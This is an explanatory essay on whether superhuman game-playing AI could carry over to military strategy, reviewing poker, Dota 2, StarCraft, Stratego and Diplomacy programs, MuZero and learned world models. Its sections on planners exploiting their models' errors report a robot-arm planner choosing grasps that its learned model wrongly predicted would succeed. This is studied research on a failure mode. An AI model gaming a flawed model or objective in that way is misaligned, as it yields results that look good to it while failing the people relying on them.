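This is Waymo's own analysis, but it draws on public crash reports, and the company publishes the list so others can check it. The human figures leave out freeways. They also describe average drivers, so the record shows that the cars are much safer than most people, but not that they drive better than the best drivers. Crash rates also don't measure how well a car now follows a police officer's directions.

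Waymo's engineers used the real miles to correct the simulator, so it is hard to tell how much of this safety came from simulation. Waymo (2026) announced in February that its simulator would generate traffic with a learned model, a network that predicts what happens next. The Decoder reports that the model builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a huge range of videos, and that this training lets Waymo simulate situations its cars have never encountered.

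### Why opponents are harder to simulate than bodies and vehicles

The drones did worst when other racers got in their way. Swift ignored its opponent and flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. MonoRace's drone came only third in a race between four drones because it could not avoid the others. Both programs had learned to fly a course as fast as possible, a task that depends mostly on physics.

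Air and motors behave the same way even after a program has learned to exploit them. Engineers can therefore measure the gap between the simulator and the real drone once, and the correction stays valid until they change the drone. If they cannot measure the gap, they can guess a range that probably contains the true value. The drone can also correct small errors in flight. MonoRace's network issues new motor commands 500 times a second, so an error caused by a mistaken assumption about drag has little time to grow. In a war, by contrast, a mistaken assumption about morale may go unnoticed for months.

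Opponents also look for the places where a simulator is wrong. If a simulator misjudges 1% of situations, those situations will come up about 1% of the time on the road, where most other drivers are also trying to avoid a crash. But an enemy who discovers them will try to bring them about in every battle, so the average error rate is a poor measure of safety against an enemy.

The Generals.io agent practised only against copies of itself and then beat the best humans, so an agent can sometimes learn to beat people without training against them. The rules define every move a human player can make, and the simulator computes the consequences exactly. In a two-player zero-sum game, optimal play guarantees a minimum expected result against any opponent, so the closer self-play comes to it, the less a particular human's habits matter.

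Some real conflicts may come close to these conditions. A hacker who has an accurate copy of a target's computer network can rehearse an attack many times, at least until the defenders change the network. An invasion does not come nearly as close, because the defenders have a strong incentive to prepare something that the attacker's simulator leaves out.

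## Which features of chess later systems have done without

Chess has several features that help a program, besides a perfect simulator, fixed rules and a clear reward. Both players see the whole board. They take turns, usually choosing from about 35 legal moves. There are only two players, one's gain is the other's loss, and neither needs to talk. War and diplomacy have none of these features, so after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 a critic could have named any of them as the reason that skill at games would not carry over. Researchers have since built programs for games that lack them.

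### Hidden cards

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two cards that the other cannot see, and both can bet almost any amount. The way a chess program searches ahead fails here, because the right decision in one part of the game can depend on parts the players never reach.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show this with a small example. A coin lands heads or tails, and only player 1 sees it. She can sell it, which earns her $0.50 on average if it is heads and loses her $0.50 if it is tails. Otherwise player 2 guesses how it landed, and she loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong. If he guesses heads with probability q, her average result from letting him guess is

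1 − 2q when the coin is heads, and 2q − 1 when it is tails.

At q = 1/4, she gets the same from the guessing stage as from selling, and he can do no better. If tails were the side that sells for a profit, his best q would be 3/4, even though the guessing stage would be unchanged. A program that looked only at the guessing stage therefore could not determine which value of q to use.

Before play, Libratus, the poker program that Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, computes a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version of the game that treats similar bets as the same. Later in each hand, it recomputes its strategy for the rest of that hand in finer detail, under a constraint meant to keep the new strategy from being easier to exploit than the blueprint. If an opponent bets an amount that the blueprint leaves out, Libratus adds that bet and recomputes.

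In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, who shared a prize pool of $200,000. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards). An earlier program, Claudico, had lost to professionals by over 90 thousandths per hand, and Schmid notes that this result was on the edge of statistical significance even after 80,000 hands. Libratus's larger margin over a longer match is good evidence that it was superhuman at the two-player game. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Brown recalls people in poker telling him they had not believed such a margin was possible.

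A rival program, DeepStack, also beat professionals, but the paper *DeepStack* (2017) claims only "expert-level" play, and *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes those professionals as non-elite.

### Six players at the table

Von Neumann's guarantee does not hold for games with more than two players. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by moving alone. But there are infinitely many even spacings, and if each player aims for a different one, they probably won't end up evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on provably good play and aimed to beat professionals instead.

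Their program, Pluribus, also starts with a blueprint, which it learns by self-play. After a practice hand, it returns to each of one player's decisions, works out what the alternatives would have earned, and makes the better ones more likely. This makes heavy use of resets. During a match, it looks a few moves ahead and allows for each player then following either the blueprint or one of three versions of it, which fold, call or raise more often. Considering several continuations discourages plans that work only if the opponents never adjust. Learning the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144.

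Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker, facing five of them at a time. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Brown and Sandholm call the program superhuman. They are probably right, but the evidence is weaker than for Libratus, because the 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97 thousandths.

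Facebook, which worked on Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, described it as the first program to beat top professionals in a major benchmark game with more than two players or teams. The game, six-player poker, has more players than chess but still gives them little reason to cooperate.

### Continuous play and thousands of actions

Video games such as Dota 2 are not played in turns. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight over a map, and each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that made about 20,000 decisions per game, each from among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

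Each hero had its own copy of one network with about 159 million weights. The network trained by self-play over ten months, playing 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The reward included extra points for things like collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues found these extra points important for training.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 public games and lost 42 of them. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it also won 99% of the games played to the end. The game was restricted to 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy, and the program received the state of the game as data instead of reading a screen.

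Berner and colleagues call this superhuman. If that means reliably beating the best players, two games are too few to show it, since a team evenly matched with its opponent has a 25% chance of winning both. Brown and Sandholm also noted in 2019 that people had learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft programs as they gained experience against them. They suggested that this happened because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, a strategy that experience does not help an opponent to beat.

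DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player runs an economy and commands an army in real time. It first learned from records of human games, then improved by playing in a "league" of agents, some of which trained specifically to beat others. During training, its value estimate could use information hidden from the player, which made learning easier.

AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in late 2018, though it later lost an exhibition game to one of them. In 2019, under tighter limits on what it could see and how fast it could act, it played at a professional but not superhuman level, reaching Grandmaster, the top league of the online ladder, and ranking above 99.8% of active players.

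### Forty hidden pieces

Stratego is a board wargame in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with the 1,326 pairs of cards a poker opponent can hold. Libratus's methods require too much computation at that scale.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned by self-play and did not search. Ordinary self-play in such games tends to go round in circles, like a rock-paper-scissors player who switches to paper to beat rock, then to scissors to beat paper. DeepNash avoids this by changing the reward:

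new reward = game reward − η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + the matching term for the opponent.

Here π(a) is the probability the player gives to action a, π_ref(a) is the probability under a reference policy, and η scales the penalty for moving away from the reference. With the penalty, learning settles on one point. DeepNash then makes that point the new reference and repeats the process. In simple games, the successive points provably approach an equilibrium.

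DeepNash learned to bluff without seeing any human games. In one match it used a Scout, a weak piece, to chase a much stronger piece as if it were the Marshal. The opponent attacked the supposed Marshal with his Spy, the only piece that can capture a Marshal by attacking it, and lost the Spy.

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, and placed third in the site's yearly and all-time rankings. It could not negotiate draws and trained under simplified rules for them. Perolat and colleagues claim that it plays at the level of a human expert. Their training settings imply that it trained on about 5.5 billion games, with 7.21 million updates on 768 games each.

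A much smaller project went further and achieved a superhuman result. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) report that over three weeks their program Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. Niemeijer received extra money for each win or draw and could study the program's habits between games, while the program did not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

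Ataraxos also penalises its network for deviating from a reference policy, but it starts with a strong penalty and large updates and reduces both during training. This makes progress quick early on and stable later. It also brings back search. A second network, trained on the program's own games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples many possible arrangements of those pieces from this network, plays out its candidate moves under them, and shifts towards the moves that do best.

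Training cost a few thousand dollars and took 163 million games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash played. Sokota and colleagues estimate the computing cost at roughly a five-hundredth of DeepNash's. Some of the saving came from a faster simulator, but the program also learned more from each game, since it needed far fewer of them. This weakens the argument that superhuman strategy will always need billions of practice runs. Still, 163 million is far more than could be played in the real world, since games of an hour each would take about 18,600 years to play one after another.

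### Seven players who need allies

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power and try to control most of the 34 supply centres on a map. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but players can rarely advance without support from allies. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

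*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when a program learns Diplomacy only by playing itself. An earlier program, DORA, had learned this way and become superhuman at a two-player version. In the seven-player game, it did well alongside copies of itself but badly with other players. The copies had settled on ways of cooperating that people do not share.

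Diplodocus, the program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained at Meta, adds human records to DORA's method. A network first learns to imitate moves from human games, which gives a policy τ. In self-play and search, each player then maximises

u(π) − λ D(π‖τ),

where u is the expected score from playing policy π and D measures how far π departs from human play. A large λ produces a humanlike player, and a small λ produces one that mostly pursues its own score. Diplodocus assumes that the others have a range of λ values and gives itself a low one. It therefore plans for people who are reasonably sensible but recognisably human.

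Bakhtin and colleagues ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Four programs played 50 games each. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third, and DORA came 32nd. The games had five-minute turns and ended at random dates to keep them to a few hours. The researchers claim expert-level play, but warn that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. *AI Finds A Way* refers to systems that play "variants of Diplomacy at superhuman levels". This is accurate for DORA's two-player version, but the tournament does not show it for seven players.

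Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, played the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. Its planning component, which was related to the one in Diplodocus, chose moves and predicted what others would do, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league with short turns. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Meta called this human-level play. The result does not show that Cicero could beat the best negotiators.

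Cicero needed human games because, unlike a chess program, it had to communicate with people. Two copies of a program could learn that "banana" means "I will support your army into Munich". They would cooperate perfectly and win, and the reward would give them no reason to use English. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that no amount of computing power solves this, because the rules of the game do not determine which language or customs the other players use. Cicero learned them from about 40,000 online games with their messages. It also had to learn which offers people accept and which promises they believe.

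### How far the list goes

| Feature of chess removed | System | Year | Result against people | Supports that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Libratus | 2017 | Superhuman | All three |
| Two players | Pluribus | 2019 | Superhuman, on thinner evidence | All three |
| Turns, few legal moves | OpenAI Five | 2019 | Beat the world champions in a restricted game; not shown to be superhuman | All three during a match; the rules changed several times in training |
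| Turns, few legal moves | AlphaStar | 2019 | Professional level | All three |
| Full information, on a huge scale | DeepNash | 2022 | Expert level | All three |
| Full information, on a huge scale | Ataraxos | 2025 | Superhuman | All three |
| Two players, turns, pure opposition | Diplodocus | 2022 | Expert level | All three, plus human records |
| The same, and no talk | Cicero | 2022 | Human level | All three, plus human records |

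One reading of the table is that systems have steadily done without more of these assumptions and will eventually do without the rest. The record on hidden information supports this, since programs went from handling two hidden cards to handling 40 hidden pieces in eight years, and the last step cost little. Commanders' incomplete information and large number of options are therefore no longer good reasons to argue that war is beyond AI.

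The trend is much less clear for alliances and negotiation. All the clearly superhuman results are in games where each side can treat the other as an enemy. Programs that needed human partners used records of human play and reached expert or human level. That gap may close too. Stratego programs stayed at expert level for three years until somebody found a better method, so the lack of a superhuman result is only weak evidence of a permanent barrier.

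The other reading is that every system kept an exact simulator, fixed rules and a defined score, so the table provides no evidence about doing without them. Some of the researchers limit their own claims in similar terms. Sokota and colleagues limit theirs to problems for which someone can build "fast, accurate simulators", and Berner and colleagues to contests between two opposed teams that a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel.

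OpenAI Five partly did without fixed rules, because the publisher of Dota 2 released new versions of the game while the program was training. OpenAI moved the program to the latest version eight days before its match with OG, keeping what it had already learned. A new network later trained for two months on the final version alone and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Stable rules were only part of its advantage, since it also started with the final network design and training settings.

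This second reading is correct as a description, but it cannot show that the supports are necessary. Every system in the table had all three, so the table has nothing to compare them with. (MuZero, which plans with a learned model, provides a better test.)

The Diplomacy programs come closest to a comparison, because their simulator computed the board exactly but could not simulate how human players behave. A program trained by self-play alone came 32nd, and one trained by much the same method with human records came first. So the missing part of the simulator mattered, and data could make up for much of it. The data came from a large archive of games people played on one map under one set of rules, and no such archive exists for wars.

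## Planning with a learned model instead of the rules

AlphaZero could look ahead because the rules of the game let it compute the position after any move. Nobody can write such rules for a war. But a program could instead learn from experience what its actions lead to, and search with this learned model. If such programs became as strong as AlphaZero, they would undermine the second premise of the simulator objection, that programs could not have become superhuman at games without exact simulation.

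### How MuZero works

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known attempt. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, kept AlphaZero's tree search but took the simulator out of it. In its place they put a neural network with three parts:

- The representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns what the program has observed so far, such as the recent board positions, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
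- The dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each move and a value estimate, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

To choose a move, MuZero applies h once to the real position. The rest of the search happens inside the network, where g computes the state after each imagined move and f rates it. In board games MuZero runs 800 simulated lines per move, the same number as AlphaZero. It can look up the legal moves in the current position but not in imagined ones, so its search can include illegal moves and even continue past checkmate. This does little harm because the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games, and it is trained to keep predicting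 the same result after a game ends.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played. It gives h the position at time t, then gives g the next five moves from the game, one at a time, without the boards they led to. After each move, it compares its three predictions with the record of the game. Training reduces

l = Σₖ [lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖², for k = 0 to 5.

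Each term in the brackets measures a mismatch. The first compares the actual reward u with the predicted one. The second compares the value estimate with z, the final result in board games or, in Atari games, the points from the next few moves plus an estimate of the rest. The third compares the network's move probabilities with π, the probabilities from the search. The last term keeps the weights small, as in AlphaZero.

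This formula doesn't compare the hidden state with the board, so any list of numbers will do if it leads to good predictions of reward, value and moves, even if nobody could draw the position from it. In an Atari game, the network can ignore a flickering background that never affects the score, which leaves more of its capacity for things that affect the result. But people can't easily inspect the model for mistakes, because the hidden state may contain nothing that corresponds to, say, the position of a knight.

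### How well it played

Schrittwieser and colleagues played MuZero against AlphaZero and found that it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a somewhat smaller network. In Go, they also gave both programs up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches in training. MuZero improved as much as AlphaZero, which searched using the true rules, so errors in MuZero's learned model did not noticeably build up in the longer searches.

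MuZero was also trained on 57 Atari video games and outscored the previous best program in 42 of them. Its median score was 2,041% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The testers were not champions, so this is weaker evidence of superhuman skill than the board-game results.

Extra search helped much less in Atari than in Go. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned model was less accurate in Atari. The network's first choice may also have been so good that search could barely improve it, since MuZero played well with only one simulation per move.

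### The rules still supplied the practice

MuZero searched without the rules, but it trained on games played under them, and it could play as many as it needed. During training, a program with the actual rules of chess carried out each move, detected the end of the game and scored the result. If an error in the learned model made a losing move look good, MuZero played it, lost, and trained on the loss. It kept its latest million games as training data.

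The Atari version used 20 billion frames of play per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Another version searched old recordings again with its newest network. It needed only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was 731%.

MuZero is therefore only a partial answer to the objection. It shows that a program can become superhuman without using an exact simulator to look ahead during play, but not that it can do without a huge supply of real episodes in which mistakes do no harm and the results are always correct. Training a government's strategist in the same way would require a very large number of real wars.

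MuZero also played only against itself in training, so it learned to face an opponent that chooses moves the way it does. Schrittwieser and colleagues left out games with hidden information, such as poker, and assumed that each action has only one possible outcome.

### How good the learned model was

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined the learned model separately from the rest of the program. The researchers trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned.

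Predictions a step or two ahead were very accurate. Errors grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's usual behaviour, and were largest for actions the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also made very inaccurate predictions about the better policies those agents learned later. This limits what search can discover, because a planner is unlikely to choose a better policy if its model predicts too low a value for it.

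He and colleagues then searched with the learned model and with the true one, removing the value estimates so that the outcome depended mainly on the model. In some searches the network's move probabilities steered the program towards familiar actions, and in others all actions started out equal. Without steering, search with the learned model failed completely at landing the spacecraft and at Breakout, and on the pole it did far worse than search with the true model. The learned model was more useful when the search was steered, improving on the network's unaided choices in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though by much less than the true model did, and not at all in Breakout.

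These tasks are much simpler than Go and have only one player, and the search was weaker than MuZero's usual one because it had no value estimates. So the results don't contradict MuZero's success at board games. But the network's probabilities also steered the search in Go, so MuZero's success there doesn't show that its model was accurate about moves the search would rarely try. A general often wants to do something the enemy has never seen before, and a model that learned from past operations would probably be least reliable about such plans.

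### Why planners find their models' errors

A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted value. That value can be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it, and a planner that compares more plans will encounter more overestimates.

In an invented example, the true values of the available plans average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The model's errors are random, with an average of zero and the same standard deviation. The planner picks the plan that the model rates highest.

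| Plans compared | Predicted value of the chosen plan | Its true value | True value if the model were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 55 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 61 | 66 |
| 1,000,000 | 84 | 67 | 74 |

The predictions become increasingly exaggerated as the search widens, but the true value of the chosen plan also keeps rising, so a model can be far too optimistic and still be worth using.

The result changes if the model makes larger errors about unfamiliar plans, as He and colleagues found. If the planner compares 500 familiar plans, with errors as before, it chooses one with a true value of about 61 points. If we add 500 unfamiliar plans that are just as good on average but whose errors are four times as large, the planner will nearly always choose one of those, with a predicted value of about 113 points and a true value of about 54. The extra options reduce the true value of the chosen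 plan from about 61 to about 54, which is why it helps to steer a search towards familiar actions.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that exploited its model in this way while controlling a simulated robot arm that had to move a cube. The learned model predicted that some grasps that missed the cube would "magically" attach it to the arm, and the planner chose those grasps. The researchers ran the planner in the true environment, added its failures to the model's training data, and retrained both the planner and the model. Success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6%, and with a second learned model it rose from 66.6% to 84.8%. MuZero makes this kind of correction continually during training, but in a war each correction might mean losing a battle.

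Keeping the search close to familiar actions takes less computation. According to *Back on Track* (2026), another study of planning with learned models, this reduces exploitation of the model's errors but does not eliminate it.

A more powerful search does not always exploit a model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners in a simulated navigation task. All of them overestimated their results by 2.05 to 2.19 points when planning ten steps ahead. The researchers had expected some overestimation because of how they trained the value estimate, and they found no evidence that their stronger method exploited the model more than random sampling did.

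*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem formally. A learned model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π is better in reality but π′ is better according to the model. The paper proves that if the set of policies is large enough, exploitability is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks them all exactly as they rank in reality. But the two misordered policies may both be poor ones that no planner would choose, or may differ by a negligible amount, so a planner can still succeed with an exploitable model.

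### How much a small error can cost

There is a limit on how far a slightly inaccurate model can misjudge a policy. Suppose that each step brings a reward between 0 and R, and that a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one, where γ is slightly less than 1. The highest possible value is then R/(1 − γ). Let ε be the model's total variation error per step, which is the most by which it can be wrong about the probability of any event at the next step. The model's estimate of a policy's value can be wrong by at most

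γεR/(1 − γ)².

Kearns and Singh published the result behind this bound, the simulation lemma, in 2002. At each step, the model's future departs from the real one with probability at most ε. A departure can reduce the total reward by at most all that remains, R/(1 − γ). Adding up the expected loss over all steps, with each step discounted, gives the formula.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 99 on a scale from 0 to 100. So with a 1% error per step, the bound guarantees almost nothing about a plan of about a hundred steps.

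The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that each departure replaces the best possible future with the worst, that errors never cancel out, and that the program never recovers. It also counts some losses twice, since a program that has already lost everything can't lose it again. The chance that the model and reality still agree after t steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, and using this to calculate the bound lowers the maximum error from 99 to about 50. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a tight form of the lemma, which Lobel and Parr proved in 2024, to calculate a "safe horizon" over which a planner can rely on its model to within a chosen margin.

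Model errors do much less harm when plans are shorter. With γ = 0.9, which limits the planner to roughly the next ten steps, the same 1% error can cause a mistake of at most 0.9 on a scale of 10. A program that looks a few steps ahead, acts, and then observes the real situation again can often correct an error before it grows.

Some decisions in war come close to the worst case. An army whose landing fails may lose everything it still hoped to win, and it can't look again and choose a different beach. The enemy will also try to make each mistake as damaging as possible.

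### Learning from recordings alone

MuZero needed to keep playing the real game. Other researchers have tried to train systems entirely inside a model learned from existing recordings. This is closer to the situation of someone who has records of wars but can't start new ones.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a landscape, gather materials and make tools. They used 2,541 hours of video of people playing, with each mouse movement and key press recorded. That is about a year of play at seven hours a day, far less than the decade of play per game that the main Atari version of MuZero used.

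Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the next video frame from the previous frames and the player's actions. It then learned to copy the players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it trained by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions, without playing the real game until the test.

In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. An agent that started from a general model of images and language but only imitated the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Hafner and colleagues report that practice inside the learned model helped most with the hardest steps. Dreamer 4 is still far below human level, since experienced players take about 20 minutes on average to find a diamond.

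A person also attempted 16 tasks inside the learned model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model of Minecraft. But the model's memory covered only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. A model used to plan a military campaign would have to keep track of troops and supplies that may stay out of sight for weeks.

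The model needed a record of the player's actions for only a small part of the footage. With actions for just 100 of the 2,541 hours, it predicted the effects of actions at least 85% as well as it did with actions for all of them. This is encouraging for fields with plenty of footage but little information about who decided what.

The model could predict fights with Minecraft's monsters, but the monsters behave in simple, repetitive ways that a network can learn much as it learns what happens when a player breaks a block. Dreamer 4 did not face an opponent who studied its play and changed tactics in response.

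### Generated worlds

Waymo built its new driving simulator on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which can generate many different scenes for a user to move around in. Hafner and colleagues say that models like Genie 3 have learned from games as well as real video.

In 2025 these models still had trouble simulating the exact physics of objects and game mechanics. Hafner and colleagues thought this made them less useful for training agents. Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and a single "interact" button. Many models of its type also needed several expensive chips to run one scene in real time, so training an agent in thousands of scenes at once would cost a great deal.

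The people in a generated scene do what the model predicts from its training videos. This may be adequate for pedestrians crossing a road, but an enemy commander has goals and hidden plans, and reacts to what the other side has just done. A video model has no separate component that works out the best reply, so it will predict good replies only if it has learned them from its training data. DeepMind could add such a component, but would then have to model how people choose.

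### Language models that write the rules as code

In a third approach, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025, *Code World Models for General Game Playing*) gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in plain English and records of five matches. The model wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves, computed the next position and scored the result. Automatic tests checked the program against these records, and the model corrected the errors they found. An ordinary tree search then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each.

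A language model can read a game's rules instead of working them out from results, so this approach needs far less data than MuZero. Lehrach and colleagues tried it on ten games, including four they invented so that the language model could not have seen them. In nine of the ten, a search using the language model's version of the rules did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. In the five games without hidden information, it also played about as well as a search using the true rules.

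The method had trouble with gin rummy, a card game with a complicated scoring procedure. After 500 attempts to correct it, the code still predicted fewer than 80% of test moves correctly. All the opponents in these experiments were programs, so the results don't show how the method would do against strong human players.

The search treats the opponent as a player who wants to win, but it estimates many positions by playing random moves for both sides until the game ends. To estimate an opponent's hidden cards, it assumes the opponent was equally likely to make any legal move. It can therefore rule out hands that don't fit the moves so far, but it doesn't treat a large bet as a sign of strong cards and can't recognise a bluff.

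The written rules can also be incomplete. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, added a rule to a small chess-like game: after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided only 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of those between competent programs, which often manoeuvred until the limit. If a rule affects a share r of random games, a test on N of them misses it completely with probability

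(1 − r)ᴺ.

When r = 2.53%, a test on 40 games has a 36% chance of missing the rule, and a test on 200 games has a 0.6% chance.

A program that searched without this rule scored 40.4% against an opponent that had it, compared with 49.5% in a fair match. The incomplete code was wrong about less than 2% of the positions its own search visited, but those positions decided many of the games. When a language model wrote the code from incomplete rules and the code passed the test, the program scored only 34.5%. These results come from one small game, in a preprint by a single author, but the same thing could happen wherever skilled players seek out situations that are rare in ordinary records. For example, a model of war might predict years of patrols and exercises correctly and still be wrong about the first week of an invasion.

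More examples did not solve the problem. The language models that Aguilar Martín tested could turn a written rule into code, but none worked out the missing rule from recorded games in which it had applied. When he supplied the complete rules, the code passed the test in all 20 runs and scored 47.1%. Before supplying a missing rule, a military planner would have to notice that something was missing, whereas a board game's designer can write the rule down in one sentence.

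## Playing when the rules are altered or unknown

Noticing a missing rule is only one of the problems a player can have when the rules are not fixed and known. There are four cases, and a program can do well in one and badly in another:

- Somebody announces a new rule before play begins, as when a treaty bans a weapon from next year.
- Somebody announces a new rule during play, as when a neutral country closes its ports to one side halfway through a war.
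- A rule changes and nobody announces it, as when an enemy secretly learns to jam a missile.
- Nobody has ever stated the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both.

### A new rule announced beforehand

Take the earlier noughts-and-crosses position, with X to move, and suppose that three in a row now loses the game.

```
X | 1 | O
O | O | X
2 | X | 3
```

| X plays | Worst case under the old rule | Worst case under the new rule |
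|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |

A search program only needs its scores for winning and losing swapped. It then plays out the same six lines and chooses square 1, which guarantees at least a draw. A network that learned under the old rule still gives square 2 a probability of 87.5%. If X plays there, O takes square 1 and X has to complete the bottom row and lose. The network's only input is the position, so it has to train again under the new rule.

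Search compensates less for a rule change in a large game. A chess program's value estimates would still reflect the old rules, and AlphaZero's search might barely explore a move that the new rule had made good, because the network would still assign it a low probability. If developers know about the change in advance, they can add the new rule to the simulator and retrain the program using existing methods, though this takes time.

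A network can also fail to learn the principle behind a game whose rules never change. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. The best strategy needs only simple arithmetic. When the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is losing if every column has an even number of 1s, as with piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11).

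Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on this game for their paper *Impartial Games*. According to Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works, the programs managed small boards but missed winning moves despite heavy training, and their predictions came close to random guessing as the board grew. One likely reason is that adding a single match to any pile turns a lost position into a won one, so positions that look nearly the same have opposite values, which is less common in chess and Go. The programs had an exact simulator, fixed rules and a clear reward, so these conditions do not guarantee superhuman play.

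Unlike game-playing networks, language models can read a new rule. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they play after reading new rules. Its program generates two-player betting games with new combinations of rules and writes a rulebook for each. One game uses eight cards, lets players peek at an opponent's card with a 50% risk of having to pay a chip, and takes three points off a hand for each king. Twelve models played 40,412 matches across 50 of these games, with the rulebook but no practice and no memory of earlier deals.

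The researchers could compute optimal play for 27 of the games. Over 1,080 matches against an optimal opponent, the five frontier models broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest models lost 0.88. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a choice that lost it nothing against this opponent in 99.1% of the decisions the researchers could score.

Breaking even against a perfect player is limited evidence of skill, since someone who always plays rock also breaks even against a perfectly random opponent in rock-paper-scissors. The strongest models tended to make the same move every time in situations where optimal play is random. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could exploit this to gain only about 0.06 chips per deal against the best models, if the models' other moves were optimal. The study shows that a system can play small strategy games very well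 after reading the rules once, without the millions of practice games that self-play would use. It doesn't show superhuman play, because the most complex games were too large to solve and no humans took part.

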